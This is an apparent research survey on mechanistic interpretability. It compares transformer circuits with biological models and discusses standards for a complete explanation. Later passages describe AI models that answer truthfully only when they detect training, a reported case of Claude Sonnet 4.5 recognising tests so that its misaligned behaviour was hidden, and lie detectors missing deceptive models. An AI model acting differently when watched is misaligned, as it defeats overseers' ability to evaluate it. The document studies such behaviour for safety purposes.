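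Even an exact copy of a model can diverge from the original. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models that always chose the most probable token, so there was no deliberate randomness. They varied only the type and number of processors and how many questions the computer handled at once, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another, so the two texts differed from that word on.

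For a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three problems, across twelve setups. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both variations disappeared when the researchers used more precise, 32-bit numbers. A model of similar size that answers more briefly varied by 1.7 points and about 200 tokens. The reproducibility ceiling is practically 1 for a single pass, but it can be considerably lower for a long run unless everyone uses the same setup or precise enough numbers.

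Feedback can also make a long run more predictable than a single step. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on, the wording settles into a repeating cycle. This happened across several models, text lengths and prompts, and switching between models or prompts along the way disrupted the cycles only slightly.

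Farid studied a simpler kind of cycle, in which a model keeps repeating the same phrase. The model's chance of escaping depends on the gap between the logits of the repeated token and its best competitor, and on the temperature T, a setting that makes less probable tokens more likely when raised. The competitor is e^(−gap/T) times as likely as the repeated token. With a gap of 5, this ratio is about 1/150 at T = 1 and about 1/22,000 at T = 0.5. Farid found that in GPT-2 and Pythia the gap grows as the phrase repeats, then levels off, so someone who measured it only at the first repetition would expect the model to escape sooner than it does.

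Farid tried three ways of breaking these loops, including raising the temperature when one began. All three removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best constant temperature. Farid attributes the loops to the text already written, which stays in place when the temperature changes. This text is a kind of internal state, but it is much easier to study than a worm's, because researchers can read it, edit it and restart the model from any point. *Chaos in reason* (2026) applies measures of stability and divergence to whole chains of reasoning, to complement the study of circuits.

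### The Clock and the Pizza

Different mechanisms can perform the same task in artificial networks, as they did in the simulated crustacean circuits. The best-known example is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 4 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock face with 59 hours. Many of these networks represented the numbers as points around a circle, and Zhong and colleagues identified two ways of computing the answer from those points.

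The Clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles, much as an hour hand moves on by four hours. The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line gives the answer. With p hours on the clock and w = 360°/p, the logit for a possible answer c is

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

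For the right answer, cos(w(a + b − c)) is 1. The Clock's logit is then always 1, but the Pizza's depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On a 12-hour clock:

| Sum | Clock's logit for the right answer | Pizza's logit for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 5 = 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza fails on 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The trained networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three.

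The logits of the complete Clock and Pizza networks showed which algorithm each used, but their answers could not, because both networks were 100% accurate. In a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits from each circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%. As Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced constant attention with ordinary attention, the trained networks switched from Pizza to Clock. However, only about a third of the one-layer networks, and 6–12% of deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clean circles, so many of the others may use neither algorithm.

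Later researchers dispute how different the two algorithms are. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained hundreds of networks and re-examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The Clock algorithm should produce a ring of points after the attention step, and the Pizza algorithm a filled disc, but both published networks produced a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

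McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks that learn modular addition all follow one general scheme. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and several groups together leave only one candidate. Similarly, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. They accept that quite different circuits can carry out this scheme.

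The networks seem to have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought, but the logit for the right answer depended much less on the distance between the two numbers in the published Clock network than in the other. Whether they have the same mechanism therefore depends on what we want to predict. The general scheme is enough to predict that both will add correctly, but we need the details to predict how confident each will be about 10 + 4.

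Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study in which the same name mover head in a language model carried different internal signals for different sentence templates, although its role stayed the same. According to *Position* (2026), researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether it would exist in a larger GPT-2 or in the same model trained from another random starting point. Neuroscientists can find the same 302 neurons in every worm, but two training runs produce no such matching parts, so researchers can't simply pool results from different models.

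### Why the gene network was easier

Davidson's model predicted gene activity across much of the early embryo, and several features of the embryo made this easier. Probably the most important is that its genes behave like switches. If a gene reaches only 80% of its usual level, it can still turn the next gene fully on, so a small error need not affect later genes. A transformer has no such general correction. Each layer adds its result to the same vector, and later layers read any errors in it, which is one reason errors compound when researchers replace all the MLPs with features. The transformer's final choice of token is more like a switch, since small errors change it only when two tokens are almost tied, as "know" and "have" were.

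Davidson could ignore exact concentrations because the genes behave like switches, but he could not ignore timing, since a 4-hour step ruined the predictions. In transformers, researchers know the order of every step exactly, but the sizes of the signals matter. In the sparse model that counted brackets, for example, the strength of an averaged signal determined when the model would make mistakes.

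Development also mostly runs in one direction, as does a single pass through a transformer. If each step takes 3 hours, the embryo can go through about ten successive steps in its first 30 hours, while transformers usually have between 6 and about 100 layers, according to Farid. The resemblance ends when the model generates text, because each output becomes part of the next input.

The sea urchin modellers could also draw on decades of perturbation experiments. Transformer researchers can collect far more perturbation data in much less time. But the biologists knew what to perturb, because genes are obvious parts, and they asked a much smaller question. Their main test covered 33 genes in four domains, with each gene on or off. A complete account of a language model would have to predict which of tens of thousands of tokens comes next, after any text someone might write.

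### A connectome of attention heads

*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, November 2026) maps transformers with the methods neuroscientists use on brain scans. It treats each attention head as a brain region and makes two maps. The structural map uses only the weights and shows how well the output of each earlier head matches what each later head reads. The functional map shows which heads tend to be active together on ordinary text, after a correction for the input they share.

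In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share some of their weights. Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that heads in the same group would be more similar in both the structural and activity maps, and they were. The average strength of activity correlations was 0.36 within groups and 0.18 between them. The activity result is more informative because much of the structural similarity follows automatically from the shared weights.

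An algorithm sorted the heads in GPT-2 small into communities by their activity, without any information about tasks. Li and colleagues compared these communities with the seven roles in the circuit for choosing between two names. The score was 0.37 to 0.41 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with about 0.17 when they shuffled the roles and 0.05 for a network with random weights. The functional map therefore contains some information about which heads have similar roles. But the scores cover only the 26 heads already known to be in the circuit, so the test does not show whether anyone could use the map to pick out those 26 from the model's 144.

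The two maps hardly agreed. Their correlation was −0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.08 in Llama, although it reached 0.40 in Pythia's early layers. An early comparison of the worm's connectome with whole-brain recordings also found no correlation, possibly because of connection strengths and signals missing from the connectome. But the transformer maps disagreed even though every connection strength was available, so measuring them all in the worm might not make its wiring match its activity either. The measures are crude, however, because the maps leave out the MLPs and the structural map shows how strongly one head could influence another, not whether it does so on a given text.

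Li and colleagues predicted from Llama's design which of its heads would be active together, and used the functional map only to test that prediction. They have not yet used either map to predict a new circuit, the effect of an ablation or a model's output. They describe their results as validation, and suggest using the communities to choose heads for later ablation experiments.

### The case against the analogy

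Li and colleagues call their analogy purely methodological and don't claim that transformers work like brains. But many neuroscience methods exist to cope with missing data, which makes them less useful for transformers. Neuroscientists correlate the activity of brain regions partly because they can't freely stimulate each region of a human brain. In a transformer, researchers can change the output of one head and measure the exact effect on every later one. Similar measurements for the worm's signal propagation atlas took far more effort and were much noisier. Correlations are a poor substitute for such experiments, though they may help researchers decide where to start.

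A deeper objection is that biologists begin with physical parts they can see, such as genes and neurons, while the individual numbers in the vector that passes between a transformer's layers are not natural parts. Elhage and colleagues point out that we could rotate this vector, and every weight that reads or writes it, without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose one layer writes (1, 0) and a later layer reads the first number, which is 1. If the earlier layer writes (0.6, 0.8) instead, and the later one reads 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second, it still gets 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the model's behaviour can't show which version is right.

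Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream vector has numbers, so many signals have to share the same numbers. Interpretability researchers still disagree about what a transformer's parts are, whereas worm researchers had an agreed list from the connectome and could debate what each part does.

Because of these objections, the sea urchin and the worm are a poor guide to how hard transformers will be to explain. The objections matter less for the tests biologists use. The fitted worm model gained credibility by outperforming the same model with shuffled connectomes, and that test works on any network.

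## What standard of completeness interpretability should aim for

Biologists test a model by comparing its predictions with what the real system does. Anyone who has a transformer's weights can pass every such test by running the network, so if accurate prediction were enough, the weights of any neural network would already be a complete account of it. A complete account therefore has to offer something that running the network doesn't.

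### What an account must add to the weights

An account could improve on the weights by being shorter, needing less computation or being more general. Suppose a network adds two whole numbers below 100. A table of its answers has 10,000 entries. A description of how the network adds might fit on one page, and we could also use it to predict what the network would do with 250 and 300, which are not in the table.

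Real accounts tend to have only some of these advantages. ARC's error estimate for its 10-parameter network takes far less computation than sampling. The bracket-counting circuit applies beyond the examples that led to it, since researchers used it to predict mistakes on longer lists. The six subcomponents that produce "her" after "The princess lost" are a very short explanation, but they give the word a far higher probability than the real model does.

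An account can also be short and easy to compute without explaining anything. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) treat explanation as a kind of compression, in the way that a formula and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's swings. But they point out that a zip file also compresses data, and it doesn't obviously help anyone understand the contents. Similarly, a small model that imitates a large one may give the same answers with far less computation, but if it works differently inside, nobody can use it to predict what happens when someone ablates a head in the original.

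### Does more detail make an explanation better?

The weights are about as detailed as a description of a network can be, so it matters whether detail is good in itself. Philosophers of science disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Elliott Sober favors detail because the lower-level parts produce the phenomenon, and he argues that the worst anyone can say of an explanation that includes them is that it explains too much.

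The encyclopedia's reply uses Sober's own example, that smoking causes lung cancer. Any single carcinogen in the smoke explains only some cases, while smoking makes a difference to all or most of them. Someone who wants to prevent lung cancer is better off knowing about smoking than about one of the carcinogens.

Carl Craver and David Kaplan (2020) tried to say when an explanation has enough detail. The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with a gas. The laws relating its pressure to its temperature don't describe a mechanism, but a theory of its moving molecules does. Philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation usually stop there, even though the exact forces between the molecules also affect the gas somewhat. A good standard of completeness therefore has to require a description of the molecules but not of those exact forces.

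Craver and Kaplan argue that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that relevance depends on the contrast being explained (why this happened rather than that). Craver has also denied holding that more detail is always better. A circuit could fully explain why GPT-2 small outputs "Mary" rather than "John" without explaining why it outputs "Mary" rather than "the".

A coarse quantity can sometimes replace finer ones in a prediction. In ARC's 10-parameter network, the number A is a sum of two output weights. If A is 2, the network picks the same position whether the two weights contribute 1 and 1 or 0.5 and 1.5. The sum is therefore enough to predict the network's choices, but predicting the two logits requires the separate weights.

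In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, Levy and Bechtel defend leaving out much more. They argue that scientists can often explain a mechanism's behavior from its pattern of connections alone. Their main example is research on network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in gene networks. Biology gives this view mixed support. Yan and colleagues predicted which worm neurons matter for movement without using the strengths or signs of any connections. But Ingram, Stumpf and Stark concluded that the pattern of connections in one yeast motif was not enough to explain its behavior.

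These philosophers are closer to agreement than the dispute suggests. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (2016) argues that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation doesn't need maximal detail, and Miłkowski (2016), in *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, argues that such simulations should contain only the details that make a causal difference. The remaining practical problem is finding out whether an account has left out something relevant. *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations* suggests using a mathematical model to simulate the known parts and see whether they are sufficient to produce the phenomenon.

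Davidson's laboratory ran this test on the sea urchin network, and the two genes that came out wrong showed where inputs were probably missing. Ameisen and colleagues' readable copy of a language model did much worse on a similar test, so its features clearly left out a lot that was relevant.

### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers have a more formal test of whether a simplified account is correct. Williams and colleagues credit it to Geiger and colleagues, who call it causal abstraction. Researchers write their explanation as a short program and say which part of the network holds each of the program's variables. They then change a variable in the program, make the matching change in the network, and compare the outputs. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if the outputs agree for every such change.

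Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it starts by adding a and b:

S = a + b

output = S + c

The claim is that the hidden unit h₁ holds S. Here are two networks that both add correctly:

| | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | a + b | c | h₁ + h₂ |
| Network 2 | a + c | b | h₁ + h₂ |

To test the claim, we run each network on the numbers 1, 2 and 3, but replace h₁ with the value it has when the numbers are 4, 6 and 1. In the program, S becomes 4 + 6 = 10, so the output should be 10 + 3 = 13. Network 1 outputs 13. In Network 2, h₁ becomes 4 + 1 = 5 and the output is 5 + 2 = 7, so the claim is false for that network, even though its output is always correct when h₁ isn't replaced.

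The program leaves out how the network stores S. A network could spread S over a hundred neurons and still pass, as long as the researchers have a rule for reading and changing it. So causal abstraction allows an account to omit detail and still be exactly right about what causes what. In a large network, researchers can check only a sample of changes and report how often the network's outputs match the program's.

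A network can pass this test for more than one program, as Méloux and colleagues' XOR network did. The test also lets researchers choose the reading rule. If the neurons still carry a and b separately, a complicated enough rule could add them itself and "find" S in a network that never computes it. Researchers therefore need to keep the rule simple, but there is no agreed limit on its complexity.

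### Explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a standard called explanatory faithfulness, which measures how closely the intermediate values an explanation produces at each layer match the network's activations over a given set of data. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the outputs to match. An explanation that reproduces the network's outputs through the wrong steps would do well on behavioural faithfulness but badly on explanatory faithfulness.

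The network's own weights meet this standard perfectly, so it is useful only if the explanation must also be shorter or clearer. Matching activations on ordinary data also doesn't guarantee that the explanation has the right causes. The two unconnected clocks, for example, matched every state of the oscillating pair A and B but failed under perturbation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a mechanistic explanation to be causal and falsifiable, which would rule out the clocks. But then the test depends mostly on the perturbations, as it does in causal abstraction.

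How closely the activations have to match depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one also has to choose how to measure precision. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, but guaranteeing that the model is safe would need a much more exact one.

They also restrict mechanistic interpretability to the model, which produces probabilities for the next token. But people use systems, which pick tokens, call other programs and sometimes combine several models. A complete account of the model could therefore leave much of the system's behaviour unexplained, especially when generated text feeds back into the model.

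### Grading claims and scoring predictions

The Mechanistic Validity framework gives verdicts on individual claims instead of whole networks. *Verdict Tier 5* describes the highest of its five grades, "Validated (within scope)". Besides passing five kinds of validity check, researchers have to provide:

- the function of every component, and a path from input to output without gaps
- at least one new quantitative prediction, stated before they confirmed it
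- cases outside the claimed scope where the mechanism fails
- a measure of how much of the relevant input the account covers

A claim loses this grade if someone discovers a component that the account doesn't explain, or if a quantitative prediction turns out wrong. One of the few claims that qualify is an explanation of how a one-layer transformer does modular addition. Researchers accounted for every weight matrix and correctly predicted that the model's confidence would rise and fall periodically. The framework uses multiplication as its example of a case outside the scope. This seems a weak test, because a network that has only learned to add would fail at multiplication whatever its mechanism.

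By these rules, the account of the circuit for choosing between two names falls short because nobody has explained what the circuit's MLPs do. Researchers have confirmed a quantitative prediction about the bracket-counting circuit and know a point where it fails, but their description leaves out parts with over a thousand connections. The framework is useful because it shows exactly what such accounts lack. Its weakness is that researchers choose the scope of their claims, so they could earn the highest grade for a hundred narrow claims and still be unable to predict what the model does with most texts.

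*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved* proposes judging our understanding of a model by how well we can predict its behaviour, whether or not we know the mechanism. The paper argues that asking for more from AI is a double standard, since doctors prescribe lithium and use anaesthetics without fully knowing how they work, and employers judge people by their behaviour without scanning their brains. In its proposed Predictive Understanding Benchmark, any method can compete to predict a model's behaviour under four increasingly difficult sets of conditions. The decisive test is whether a method also works on other models.

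The paper reports a pilot on Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google language model. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs and 0 if not), so lower is better. A linear probe, a simple formula that computes a prediction from the model's activations, scored 0.501 under conditions unlike those used to fit it, which is no better than guessing. Predictions based on features of the model's behaviour scored 0.104.

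This is a warning that looking inside a model doesn't necessarily improve predictions. De Varda and colleagues' comparison of circuit use with output entropy also suggests this. But a probe finds a correlation rather than a mechanism, so its failure is weak evidence against mechanistic accounts. The behavioural score also depends on how predictable the outcome was. If a model gets 90% of questions wrong, someone who always gives it a 10% chance of being right will have a Brier score of 0.09.

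An account also may not have to work on other models to be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a theory that correctly explains a neural circuit found in one kind of animal. On one influential view, finding the same circuit in other animals wouldn't make the explanation deeper, because we would learn nothing more about what the original circuit depends on. Transfer between models is a good test of a research method, but a complete account of one model could be true of that model alone.

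### The case for full explanation

The comparison with medicine is limited because doctors have given the same drugs to very large numbers of similar patients. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that nobody can test an AI system on every input it might meet, so safety also requires understanding how the whole system works. Their example is the image model CLIP, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this mistake, but it became easy to explain and predict once researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written words.

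Christiano takes this argument further in *Returning to ARC*. ARC plans to explain why a network behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then use the predictions to improve training. Suppose two models give only true answers throughout training, but one of them does so only when it detects that it is in training. Nobody could tell them apart by their training scores, which would be identical. But the explanations of why they gave true answers would differ, and we could use those explanations to predict which model will give false answers after release.

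Christiano describes this as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally assume. He thinks this is very likely, but he gives less than even odds to the second, that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training. Overall, he puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. His case for full explanation therefore depends on how valuable success would be.

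Gao, who worked on the sparse transformers that count brackets, argues that deep understanding also makes it quicker to find what is going wrong, much as a debugger shows a programmer several false assumptions at once. He thinks an approach is more likely to keep working on future systems if researchers know why it works now. He accepts that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, and wants the field to progress by passing tests that get gradually stricter.

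One reply is that a large model has absorbed too much detail from the world for any person to hold in mind. Looking up only the relevant parts for each question doesn't fully solve this, since a correct answer also requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network interferes. This difficulty arises in practice with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. ARC could avoid the limits of human memory by having an algorithm use the explanation, but would still have to find it.

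### The case for partial understanding

Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explains why his team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress, and found that most existing methods struggle with large models that act over many steps or reason at length. It now chooses problems that seem important for safety and measures progress on "proxy tasks", such as discovering a goal that other researchers hid in a model.

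The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supports this well. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features, and researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced the activations. The team spent much of 2024 reducing this error but couldn't say what a lower error meant or how low it had to be. It learned more by testing the specific prediction that a classifier built from a few of these features would work better on new kinds of data. The classifier usually did not work better. The features were more useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model.

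*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also gives an example of useful partial understanding. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activation linked to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a complete account of the model to show that the original result was misleading.

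The team acknowledges that a proxy task can also mislead researchers. A lie detector might score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now" but miss every model that deceives people without writing this. One critic objects that researchers rarely make fundamental discoveries by planning for practical benefits, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would lead to. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do.

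The value of partial understanding depends on its use. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, describes the hope of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time. Suppose we detect each concept with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. If predicting a decision requires all ten of the concepts behind it, we succeed only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If any one of three concepts would reveal deception, we miss all three only once in 1,000 cases. Partial understanding is therefore better suited to monitoring than to prediction, though we would miss deception more often if the same blind spot hid all three concepts.

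### Is the aim itself a mistake?

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott go further than Nanda. They argue that AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. They also doubt that anyone could reduce terabytes of weights to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They suggest that if someone could, the model itself could probably be far smaller. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They would rather start with patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can already use to detect and change a model's behaviour.

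Williams and colleagues reply that mechanistic explanation doesn't have to be at the lowest level. A heart and its cells are both parts of a mechanism, and neither level is more real than the other. Many interpretability researchers already work with features spread across multiple neurons. ARC's method for wide random networks tracks means and variances instead of individual signals, so it is closer to a theory of gases than to following each molecule.

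The argument about size is also less decisive than it looks. Much of a language model's size presumably goes to storing facts, and a short explanation could cover how the model retrieves them without listing them all. That explanation would be incomplete in one sense, because predicting what the model says about a particular town would still require looking up the stored fact.

The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Ameisen and colleagues' graph could not show why a model refused a request with scrambled spelling, and Bushnaq and colleagues' adversary found combinations of "unimportant" parts that severely disrupted the model's output. But higher-level descriptions also miss unusual cases. For example, the linear probe that failed in the Gemma pilot based its predictions on a pattern of activity across many neurons, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Hendrycks and Hiscott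 also judged the field's record poor in May 2025, before Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict when a model would miscount brackets.

The CLIP example gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Researchers learned something about the mechanism that ordinary tests had missed, but they did so by studying a few neurons, without a complete account of the network.

### Which requirements the cases have met

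The standards above suggest six things that an account might have to do. It might have to predict the network's behaviour on inputs like those used to build the account, and on inputs of a different kind. It might also have to predict the effects of perturbations inside the network, how often rare outputs occur, including ones too rare to appear in testing, and how retraining would change behaviour. Finally, it might have to include a bound on how wrong its predictions could be.

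In the table, "yes" means tests mostly confirmed the predictions. "Partly" means that the predictions were right only in some respects or cases, or that researchers already knew the results. A dash means the researchers reported no such test. For embryos and animals, changed inputs include unusual starting conditions, and learning is the closest equivalent of retraining.

| Account | Ordinary inputs | Internal perturbations | Changed inputs | Rare outputs | Retraining | Error bounds |
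|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea urchin gene network | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | – | – |
| Fruit fly mesoderm model | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Worm connectome with assumed strengths | No | No | – | – | – | – |
| Worm connectome with fitted strengths | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Control analysis of worm movement | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Fly brain with one free parameter | Partly | Yes | – | – | – | – |
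| Fly motion-detection model | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Simulated fish, with hints about its structure | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | – | – |
| GPT-2 small's circuit for names | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | – | – |
| Attribution graphs | Partly | Partly | No | – | – | – |
| Decomposition of a model's weights (VPD) | Partly | Partly | – | – | – | – |
| Bracket-counting circuit | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | – | – |
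| ARC's 10-parameter network | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Compact proofs for small transformers | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Wide random networks | Yes, for averages | – | – | Yes | – | Partly |

Some marks represent harder achievements than others. The control analysis predicts only whether a neuron matters for movement, while the bracket-counting circuit predicts how a mistake depends on the length of a list. Some dashes would also be easy to replace. For example, ARC's formulas for the 10-parameter network hold for any pair of numbers, so ARC could use them to calculate the error rate for inputs with a different distribution.

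So far, researchers have been able to predict rare outputs and establish error bounds only for small or random networks. The bounds for wide random networks are partial because they apply to an average over many networks and depend on several conditions.

None of these accounts has predicted the effects of retraining. Bushnaq and colleagues' emoticon edit and Minnick and colleagues' learning experiment come closest, but the first team chose the edit and the second supplied the learning rule. An account of a trained network describes its present weights, but the effects of retraining also depend on the new data and the training method. This is a serious gap for language models because developers often train them further, which can make a correct account wrong.
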